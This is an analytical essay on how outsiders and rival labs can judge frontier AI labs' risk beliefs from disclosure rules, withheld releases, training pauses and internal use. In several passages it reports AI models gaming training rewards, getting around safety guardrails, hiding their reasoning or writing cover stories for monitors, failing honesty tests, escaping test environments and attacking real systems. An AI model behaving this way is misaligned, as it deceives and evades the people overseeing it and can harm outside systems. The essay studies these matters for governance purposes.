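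The public sees a lab's plan for handling the risk, while only officials see its regular assessments of how large the risk is. California's authorities could know about a dangerous internal model months before anyone else, but even they may be relying on the company's own account, since SB 53 does not itself require an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues write that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what companies must disclose about internal models. Two labs could therefore both comply while telling regulators very different amounts.

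Companies may also read their duties narrowly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only for risks that come from getting around oversight, which SB 53 mentions as one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. An employee who used a model to plan an attack might fall under the law's wording but not clearly under OpenAI's. However, the framework's threshold for severe harm is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

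The EU Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal audit team could do this, with direct access to the board and to information that outsiders rarely get. This would help directors learn what staff are doing with unreleased models, but the public would not learn anything from this arrangement alone.

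In the United States, the largest labs have also voluntarily promised to use outside auditors. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement carries out commitments made in September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose auditors before there is an agreed standard for the audits. The hiring deadline also does not settle whether the auditors will examine training and internal use, or whether they will publish what they find.

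### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that labs should answer about any model they use for privileged tasks. They sort the questions into four categories and discuss why labs might refuse to answer them.

| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose | Labs' likely objections | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of computing power used to run internal models | Rivals could learn the lab's strategy and speed up in response; testing takes work | Tell auditors and regulators first and publish later; give summary figures |
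| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they work unsupervised; how many changes to the training system a human expert reviews | Rivals could copy working methods; the public may dislike the answers | Publish a broad summary and give trusted reviewers the details |
| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Attackers or misaligned models could learn how to avoid detection | Publish methods for training good behaviour; keep details of specific safeguards confidential |
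| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; recent incidents; how the lab reviews its rules | Embarrassment; labs may avoid looking for problems they would have to report | Keep some reviews confidential; existing rules already require much of this |

The replies mostly depend on giving different audiences different amounts of information, as companies in other industries do when they share sensitive documents with auditors. That seems to address the worry about attackers, because few people need to know exactly how a lab's monitoring works, and a reviewer who does know can find its weaknesses. It works less well for the public, because a broad summary such as "coding and data generation" adds little to what Anthropic already publishes.

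The objection about competition is harder to dismiss. Charnock and colleagues accept that if one lab revealed a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research, others might feel forced to do the same. In such cases, they would have labs give the figures only to regulators or to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. But the information that would best show outsiders how fast a lab is moving is often also the most useful to its rivals, so confidentiality will keep some of the most important facts from the public whatever the disclosure rules are.

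Labs could also use a competitor's disclosure of weaker controls to argue that their own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues think this risk is manageable.

Under one proposal, labs would start with four disclosures that place little burden on them: which worrying behaviours they monitor for and how they would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much human experts review changes to the training system. Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how they use internal models. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while reporting after changes gives more timely information but relies on labs to notice and admit the changes.

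None of this guarantees that the answers are true. Charnock and colleagues recognise that a lab could understate its risks if nobody can check, but think labs have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. This is too reassuring, because Anthropic could make its mistake about its survey without intending to deceive anyone. That mistake came to light because a reviewer could ask for more than the published text.

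In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. Whenever a lab began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to write a report arguing that this use was safe. The report could usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Information about threats from employees would go mainly to regulators, since publishing it could help a dishonest insider.

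Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to produce a report on Mythos Preview around 24 February, when staff began using it, rather than in April. The rule would be less useful for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic considered only a modest step up. Charnock and colleagues want labs to report new kinds of privileged use even when the overall risk seems unchanged, which would cover more such cases.

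AI Frontiers makes a broader case for compulsory disclosure, arguing that policymakers cannot protect internal models from theft or sabotage if they don't know what those models can do. It also calls for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that companies submit voluntarily, to start testing earlier in development.

### What stays hidden

Even if labs adopted all these proposals, outsiders would have no regular way to learn about training runs that a lab considered but never started. The proposed disclosures cover models that exist and that staff are using. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to look back at certain decisions to deploy a model internally, but a decision not to train one leaves no model to report on. The public knows about OpenAI's hold on its largest run and Anthropic's delayed pretraining run because the companies chose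 to mention them.

Abandoned training runs are almost as hard to see. A lab may stop training because a model behaves badly or performs worse than hoped, or because researchers need the computers for something else. Anthropic has not said how many of its exploratory models it abandons, or why. Charnock and colleagues considered asking labs for the total number of models in internal use but decided other information mattered more.

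Labs also rarely reveal how they divide their computing power. The figure that Charnock and colleagues propose would cover only the computing used to run models, so it would not show how much goes to pretraining, reinforcement learning or safety research. METR recommended that Anthropic track its spending on AI research, which could warn of faster progress earlier than a staff survey could. OpenAI's figures for monitoring costs and for its median researcher's use of AI omit the totals outsiders would need to calculate how much of its computing power goes into building the next model.

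## How much does a release decision reveal about a lab's judgment of risk?

Outsiders can't see how a lab divides its computing power or which training runs it abandons, so they often have to infer its beliefs from the decisions it announces. When a lab withholds a model and cites safety, it is usually worried about what customers would do with the model. The decision is much weaker evidence that the lab thinks the model is dangerous to train or use internally. Heavy use by staff is better evidence of how dangerous the lab thinks that is, though a lab under pressure from rivals may use a model it considers dangerous.

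### Likelihood ratios

Almost any lab that feared a model would hesitate to sell it, but a withheld release is good evidence of fear only if labs without that fear rarely withhold models. The *likelihood ratio* compares the two cases by dividing the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way.

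The rule for updating is simplest with odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab has a particular worry, or odds of 1 to 9. The lab then does something that worried labs do 90% of the time and unworried labs do 40% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2.25. The odds rise to 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

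### A worked example

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and judges it dangerous even for its own staff to use, dangerous only to release, or acceptable for both. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| The lab's judgment | Starting probability | Chance it withholds the model | Probability after it withholds | Chance it uses the model heavily | Probability after both |
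|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous even to use | 10% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Dangerous only to release | 30% | 0.8 | 53% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Acceptable in both respects | 60% | 0.2 | 27% | 0.9 | 32% |

Multiplying each judgment's starting probability by the chance that a lab with that judgment would withhold the model gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.12, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each by 0.45 gives updated probabilities of 20%, 53% and 27%. The 20% matches the odds calculation above because labs with the other two judgments would withhold the model 40% of the time on average.

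So far, the observer has doubled the estimated chance that the lab thinks its model is dangerous even to use, from 10% to 20%. The observer then learns that staff are using the model heavily. A lab that thought its model dangerous to use would do this only 10% of the time, and other labs would do it 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is one ninth. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:36, or just under 3%, which is lower than the 10% the observer started with.

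The result depends heavily on the assumption that a worried lab would rarely use its model. If race pressure led such a lab to use the model heavily in 60% of cases, the same two observations would leave "dangerous even to use" at 14%, "dangerous only to release" at 57% and "acceptable in both respects" at 29%. Heavy use would still lower the probability of the most serious judgment, but only from 20% to 14%. Together, the two observations would leave the observer a little more worried than at the start.

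If the lab instead withheld the model and clearly limited its own use, the probability of "dangerous even to use" would rise to 69%, or to 50% under race pressure. If we knew only that the lab had withheld the model, the probability would be 20%.

The calculation also assumes that only the lab's judgment of risk links the two decisions, but they are probably connected in other ways. A lab that doesn't serve a model to customers has more computing power left to run it for its own staff, and more to gain from doing so, since rivals have nothing as good. Both effects make heavy internal use more likely even at a worried lab, so such use is weaker evidence that the lab isn't worried.

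### Why withholding is mainly evidence about misuse

A lab that fears its model in any way will probably withhold it. In the example, a lab withholds its model 90% of the time if it judges the model "dangerous even to use" and 80% of the time if it judges it "dangerous only to release". The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so a decision to withhold hardly helps an observer tell these judgments apart. The observer thought "dangerous only to release" three times as likely as "dangerous even to use" before the decision, and still thinks it 2.7 times as likely afterwards. The decision makes "acceptable" less likely, and most of the probability that "acceptable" loses therefore goes to "dangerous only to release", which reflects fear of what outside users would do.

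Even that conclusion assumes that a lab with no safety concerns would usually release its model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives several reasons to doubt this. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help a lab's own research, such as building interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model in skills like making slides. If each new model threatens more jobs, labs may also fear that releasing it will provoke the public or the government. And Patel expects the leading labs to decide that reaching superintelligence first is worth more than selling access to their current models.

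Suppose these reasons raised the chance that a lab would withhold an acceptable model from 0.2 to 0.6. After seeing a lab withhold a model, an observer would then assign a 52% probability that it was acceptable in both respects, 35% that it was dangerous only to release, and 13% that it was dangerous even to use. The observer would have learned very little. Model 2, which Anthropic never planned to sell, is an example of this problem. If Patel is right about the incentives, withheld releases will become weaker evidence of caution as they become more common.

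A lab's stated reasons can narrow down which risks led it to hold back a model. In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, were not good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He gave a different reason for delaying the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Anthropic limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its "monitoring and controls".

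These reasons fit the division in the example. Anthropic tied the release pause to misuse by customers, and the limit on internal use to its ability to supervise the model. The limit is better evidence that Anthropic was worried about the model itself, although monitoring also guards against misuse by staff. This is easy to miss in the news coverage. CyberScoop describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, whereas *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Someone who read only CyberScoop might think that the company was just holding back a finished product.

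OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also go beyond misuse. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of honesty, among others. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. A lab worried only about misuse by its customers would be unlikely to give this explanation, so the decision to withhold the model is evidence that OpenAI was worried about the model itself. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said what its staff could still do with the model.

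Outsiders also have to decide how much to believe such explanations, since a warning that a model is dangerous advertises it as powerful. But Axios mentions a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, while another investor called the warnings credible. If the warnings annoy some of the people who fund the company, they are unlikely to be pure marketing. That is a reason to think Amodei is sincere, but it doesn't show how worried he is about any particular model.

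Patel doubts that "dangerous only to release" is a reasonable judgment. If a lab's monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the training data of the next model. He compares the lab to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby. He also claims that the problems a lab must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

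That last claim is too strong. A public model has to withstand many strangers who are trying to trick it into causing harm, and a lab can largely avoid that problem by limiting access to a small, vetted staff. Patel is more convincing when he argues that poor monitoring is bad in both places, and worse where the model can reach the training code. But a lab may disagree with him, and anyone trying to infer what the lab believes has to allow for that. If labs came to accept his argument, withholding a model would be much better evidence that they also feared using it themselves, and they would probably limit their own use more often.

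### Conduct and belief

A lab doesn't decide what to do by looking at the risk alone. It also considers what it would gain by going ahead and what it would lose if a rival got there first. In simplified form, a lab will use a model if

*B* > *p* × *H*

where *p* is the chance of serious harm as the lab sees it, *H* is how bad that harm would be for the things the lab cares about, and *B* is the benefit of use, including the benefit of not falling behind. The lab therefore goes ahead whenever *p* is less than *B* divided by *H*.

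If the harm would be 50 times as large as the benefit, the lab will use the model when it puts the chance of harm below 2%. If a close competitor makes the benefit five times as large, that limit rises to 10%. An observer who sees the lab using the model learns only that the lab's estimate is below its limit. This is why race pressure raises the example's probability of heavy use by a worried lab from 0.1 to 0.6. The lab is just as worried, but it would give up more by holding back.

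The limit also depends on whose losses the lab counts. If it ignores much of the harm to people outside the company, *H* is too small and the lab will accept more risk than those people would. A model whose risk the lab considers acceptable may therefore still be quite dangerous.

Amodei has openly weighed these considerations against each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said he thought AI could be built safely, adding, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

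Taken literally, the last statement means that Anthropic's continued work shows it still thinks safe AI is possible. That reveals very little about its view of any particular model, because someone could think that AI can be built safely with enough care and still find the model now in training alarming. The promise also has no threshold, and Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause on its own only nine months before.

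OpenAI has a similar mixture of motives. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and discusses commercial and national competition as well as human control. A company with these views might keep training a model because it thinks the risk is low, or because it thinks stopping would be riskier.

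A lab's conduct may not be its own choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. An outsider who can't tell these cases apart will credit the company for caution or blame it for recklessness that it didn't choose.

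Restraint is better evidence of worry when the lab gives up more for it, because a lab that was only slightly worried would not give up much. Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly, and Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. How much they lose is less clear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that delaying pretraining by six weeks, while other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly low.

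Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's model predicts that keeping to this rule as AI takes over research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. So the wait could slow Anthropic's progress several times as much as the six-week delay, even though it is much shorter.

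These forecasts are uncertain, and besides losing progress, a company may lose customers or have computers standing idle. But a lab with only moderate concerns could easily have taken either step. Amodei stressed that the pretraining delay was proactive and not prompted by a security incident, which also fits moderate concern better than alarm.

### What a release reveals

If the lab in this example instead releases its model, the probabilities of that decision under the three judgments are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of "dangerous even to use" then falls from 10% to about 2%, "dangerous only to release" falls from 30% to 11%, and "acceptable in both respects" rises from 60% to 87%. A release is therefore fairly strong evidence that the lab thinks that particular model is acceptable, with whatever safeguards it has added.

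A release decision is much weaker evidence of a lab's view of the larger models it is training than of its view of the released model. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported on 3 September that OpenAI presented the model as better than Anthropic's most advanced models and as a meaningful approximation of artificial general intelligence. Seventeen days later, OpenAI stopped training its strongest models. Anyone who had taken the Astra release as a sign that the company was comfortable with its next models would have been wrong.

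OpenAI did not think it safe to continue its most advanced training, but it kept releasing models during the pause. It introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, two days after training stopped, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a day after it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price.

A lab can consistently judge a smaller model safe to sell and a larger one unsafe to train. Revenue from the smaller model also helps pay for the larger one. A lab may be more willing to sell a model once its own researchers have a better one, because rivals who use the older model will still be behind. Anthropic sold its public models while its staff used Model 2.

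A release gives some information about later models if the lab plans to use the same methods on them. By releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI showed that it trusted its alignment training and safeguards at that level of capability. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra shows how quickly such trust can become outdated. The best evidence of how a lab judges a larger model is what it does with that model. For example, OpenAI stopped training its strongest models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October.

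### The models that outsiders never hear about

Outsiders learn mostly about the withheld models that labs choose to discuss, whereas the example assumes they learn about all of them. A lab's judgment of a model probably affects whether it discusses that model. A model with frightening hacking skills is good publicity, and the lab has to tell its partners about it anyway. An ordinary experimental model isn't worth announcing. Announcing a model that alarms its own developers might attract regulators and lawsuits.

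Suppose, again for illustration, that a lab announces 50% of the withheld models it thinks are dangerous only to release, 20% of those it thinks are dangerous even to use, and 10% of those it thinks are acceptable. It would then announce a third of the models it withholds.

| The lab's judgment | All withheld models | Those it announces | Those it keeps quiet about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous even to use | 20% | 12% | 24% |
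| Dangerous only to release | 53% | 80% | 40% |
| Acceptable in both respects | 27% | 8% | 36% |

Someone who studied only the announced models would conclude that labs withhold models almost entirely because of misuse. The models that worried their developers most would be twice as common among unannounced models as among announced ones. The bias could run the other way if frightened labs were the most eager to announce their models, or if their staff were more likely to leak. Outsiders can't correct for the bias because they don't know how many unannounced models there are.

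The bias is more severe for decisions not to train. A lab that judges a planned model too dangerous to build never has a finished model to withhold, so its decision doesn't appear in any list of withheld releases. Such a list is therefore not evidence that labs rarely think models are too dangerous to build.

Labs publicise internal use of a model when it reflects well on a product, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon, and usually mention limits on that use only afterwards. If a lab withholds a model and publishes nothing about internal use, that is poor evidence that staff aren't using it. They probably are, since labs normally use their best models for their own work.

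### Whose judgment is it?

The discussion so far assumes that a lab has a single judgment of risk. A real lab consists of thousands of people who disagree, and its rules for making decisions affect what a decision reveals.

Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of objecting to a release, and their opinions are independent. If any one of them can block the release, the lab will withhold the model 67% of the time. If blocking it takes a majority, the lab will withhold the model 6% of the time, even though the reviewers are equally worried. A lab may therefore withhold a model because one cautious person objected, or release it despite many people's fears because the chief executive makes the decision. Real reviewers share information and bosses, so their opinions aren't independent, which would bring the two figures closer together.

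Different people may also make the decisions about release and internal use. Safety staff, lawyers and executives may all have a say in a public launch, while research managers may have more influence over internal use. If so, a lab can withhold a model and use it heavily even if nobody there believes it is dangerous only to release. People who think it too dangerous even to use could block the release, while people who think it fine to release could approve internal use. An observer following the example would still put the chance of "dangerous even to use" at 3%, because the lab's conduct would look the same.

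There is good evidence of such disagreement at Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources and describes staff who doubt that their companies' strongest models can be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

The sources gave technical reasons for their fears. More capable models are better at gaming the rewards used in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety guardrails when that raises their score. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced models show less of it. Some have hidden it entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would trick them, and that many current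 safety methods would then fail.

All of these problems can begin before a public release. A model can deceive its monitors during training or while it works for the lab's own staff. So the employees who doubt that the models are safe to release seem, at least in part, to hold the judgment that outsiders would find hardest to detect from release decisions.

Some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others think companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives did not understand how serious the risks had become. If these employees are right, the companies' decisions are a poor guide to what the people closest to the models believe.

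Staff differ in the other direction too. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees now expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea of people surrendering their free will to AI, and disputes Axios' reporting on the subject. Even so, it would be hard to describe Anthropic's judgment of risk in a way that all its employees would accept.

Thousands of people work at these companies, so a reporter could probably find two dozen worried sources even if most of their colleagues were calm. The report is therefore better evidence that a serious dispute exists than of how many people are on each side. Some of the evidence is on the record, though. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, a senior employee with responsibility for the problem, wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", while the company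 was still training and using new models.

In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied that staff were worried. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. These requirements address only part of the concern, since some of the sources wanted OpenAI to stop training new models, whether or not it released them.

Anthropic's reply addressed the point more directly. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also cited the pretraining delay and said Anthropic might hold back even when doing so was costly. By Anthropic's own account, then, keeping a model in-house doesn't mean the company considers it safe there.

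## How should a rival lab weigh another lab's restraint?

A rival lab has as much trouble interpreting these decisions as other outsiders do, but it also has to decide what to do with its own similar models. If another lab refuses to release a model, the rival has a reason to hesitate before releasing one like it. The rival has a reason to slow its own training only if the other lab's grounds for caution also apply to training, or if the other lab has slowed its training too.

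### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave a mathematical reason for taking other people's caution seriously. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects everyone.

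In their model, *N* actors each consider taking the same step, which has a true value *V* for the world as a whole. Nobody knows *V*. Each actor's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. All of them want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If the step is harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

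1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would make the mistake 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

The group goes wrong because its highest estimate decides what happens. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay.

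Bostrom and his colleagues propose a remedy called the *principle of conformity*. Someone who cares about the common good and could take such a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. One way to achieve this is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. If they can't talk to each other, each can ask how good the step would be if everyone else had judged it less favourably, because that actor's choice makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

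Actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They lifted the moratorium after agreeing on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

The principle can discourage beneficial acts, as its proponents acknowledge. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, and much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its case on this concession. Bostrom and his colleagues argue that although the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, it could still do harm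 where such deference is weak. Deference seems weak in AI development because companies compete to be first.

The problem is worse in the AI industry than in the model, for two reasons. The actors in the model have no selfish motive, whereas a lab expects to profit from training or releasing an AI model. The labs are also a biased sample. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out anyone who thought it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A lab that counts how many of its rivals are holding back therefore misses any company that decided years ago not to build frontier models.

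### What a rival's decision is evidence about

Suppose three labs have each withheld a model, and a fourth has just finished one of similar ability. Before considering its rivals' decisions, the fourth lab thinks there is a 20% chance that releasing such a model would be harmful. It assumes a rival would have an 80% chance of withholding the model if release were harmful and a 40% chance if it weren't, since labs also withhold models for commercial reasons. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

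Each withheld model then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that release is harmful. If the three labs judged independently, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 67%. If all three relied on the same evidence, such as one government test, the fourth lab should count their decisions as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 2:4, or 33%.

The fourth lab also thinks there is a 20% chance that training its next, larger model would be harmful. If its rivals would be just as likely to withhold their models whether or not training was harmful, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the lab's estimate stays at 20% no matter how many of them withhold.

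Suppose the fourth lab also learns that all three rivals are still training larger models. If each rival would keep training with probability 0.5 when training is harmful and 0.9 when it isn't, and they decide independently, the fourth lab's estimate that training is harmful falls from 20% to 4%. But if the rivals would keep training either way because they fear falling behind, their decisions are no evidence about the danger, and the estimate stays at 20%.

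| What the fourth lab learns | Assumption about its rivals | Question | Estimate, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three withhold their models | They judged independently | Is release harmful? | 67% |
| All three withhold their models | They relied on the same evidence | Is release harmful? | 33% |
| All three withhold their models | They would be as likely to withhold whether or not training was harmful | Is training harmful? | 20% |
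| All three go on training | They judged independently, and danger would make them less likely to continue | Is training harmful? | 4% |
| All three go on training | They would continue regardless | Is training harmful? | 20% |

A lab that treated the three withheld models as three judgments against training would put the danger of training at 67%, which is far too high on these assumptions. The opposite mistake seems more likely in practice. Each lab might take comfort from the others' continued training, even though they are all training because the others are. The drop from 20% to 4% would then be unjustified.

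How much a rival should infer from a lab's restraint can depend on the lab's reasons. Suppose a lab announces that it is withholding a model because the model deceived its testers. If the lab would say this with probability 0.3 when training larger models is harmful and 0.1 when it isn't, the announcement should raise a rival's estimate that such training is harmful from 20% to 43%. OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra were of this kind. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what hackers could do with it, which should affect a rival's view of training much less, though it is a reason to protect the weights.

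### August 2026: one lab pauses and another does not

OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on training. On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The next Tuesday, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

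Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. He told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary, and that its commitment to careful scaling had not changed.

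In the example above, a lab stops training with probability 0.5 if training is harmful and 0.1 if it isn't, so a pause has a likelihood ratio of 5. One lab's pause would raise a third lab's estimate that training is harmful from 20% to 56%, and another lab's decision to continue would lower it to 41%. The two decisions don't cancel out because labs normally continue, so a pause is more surprising.

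The evidence was probably weaker than that, because some of OpenAI's reasons applied only to OpenAI. Its models had broken out of its test environment, and it needed time to repair its research systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left. A company might pause to keep its researchers even if its leaders were not very worried.

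Anthropic's decision to continue was also weak evidence that training was safe at other labs, because a lab's confidence in its own safeguards doesn't carry over to a lab with different ones. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems too. Axios notes that they did not technically escape, because someone had accidentally given them internet access during the tests. That helps explain why Anthropic could regard the incidents as test setup mistakes. But its models attacked real targets once they could reach them, and a rival had no reason to think its own models would behave better.

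In his September essay, Amodei called it a mistake to dismiss the July attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, and wrote that every frontier lab should act as if it had happened to them. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He also cited how fast AI was now helping to build AI, and concluded that companies had to slow down. Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to pause, and Amodei still rejected a full halt, so this was more a change of emphasis than a reversal. But it suggests that the company had given the incident too little weight in August.

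Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw OpenAI's pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for other labs. In her view, pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. A rival that accepts this would give more weight to what another lab had to fix before continuing than to how long it paused.

### Pacing the Frontier

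Many people inside the labs say that competition keeps them from slowing down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day, the statement had more than 1,200 signatories from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

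The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company and said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

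Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the statement's signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone. If they are right, a lab that keeps training is probably doing so whether or not it thinks training is safe. The estimate in the example stays at 20% under that assumption, so labs should take very little reassurance from one another's continued training.

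The labs also face a prisoner's dilemma, which the principle of conformity cannot solve by itself. In the unilateralist's curse, actors who all want the best outcome disagree about what it is, and sharing evidence helps. In a prisoner's dilemma, they may agree that everyone would be safer if they all slowed down, but each still does better by continuing, whatever the others do. They need a way to make promises that the others can check. Any one lab can also spoil a joint slowdown by refusing to take part, which Bostrom and his colleagues treat as the reverse case of the same curse.

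In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs but that competitors could refuse, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In a letter published that month by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. Amodei's September plan also relied on companies in democratic countries agreeing on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but he warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

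Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies set the pace at all, and points out that Amodei's company was leading the race when he proposed slowing it. A shared limit could still be a good idea even if it protects the leader's position, but that possibility is a reason for someone outside the industry to set or check it.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

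OpenAI proposed a possible measure for such a limit on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that labs should compare their models by *perplexity* and disclosed OpenAI's own figures as a first step. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

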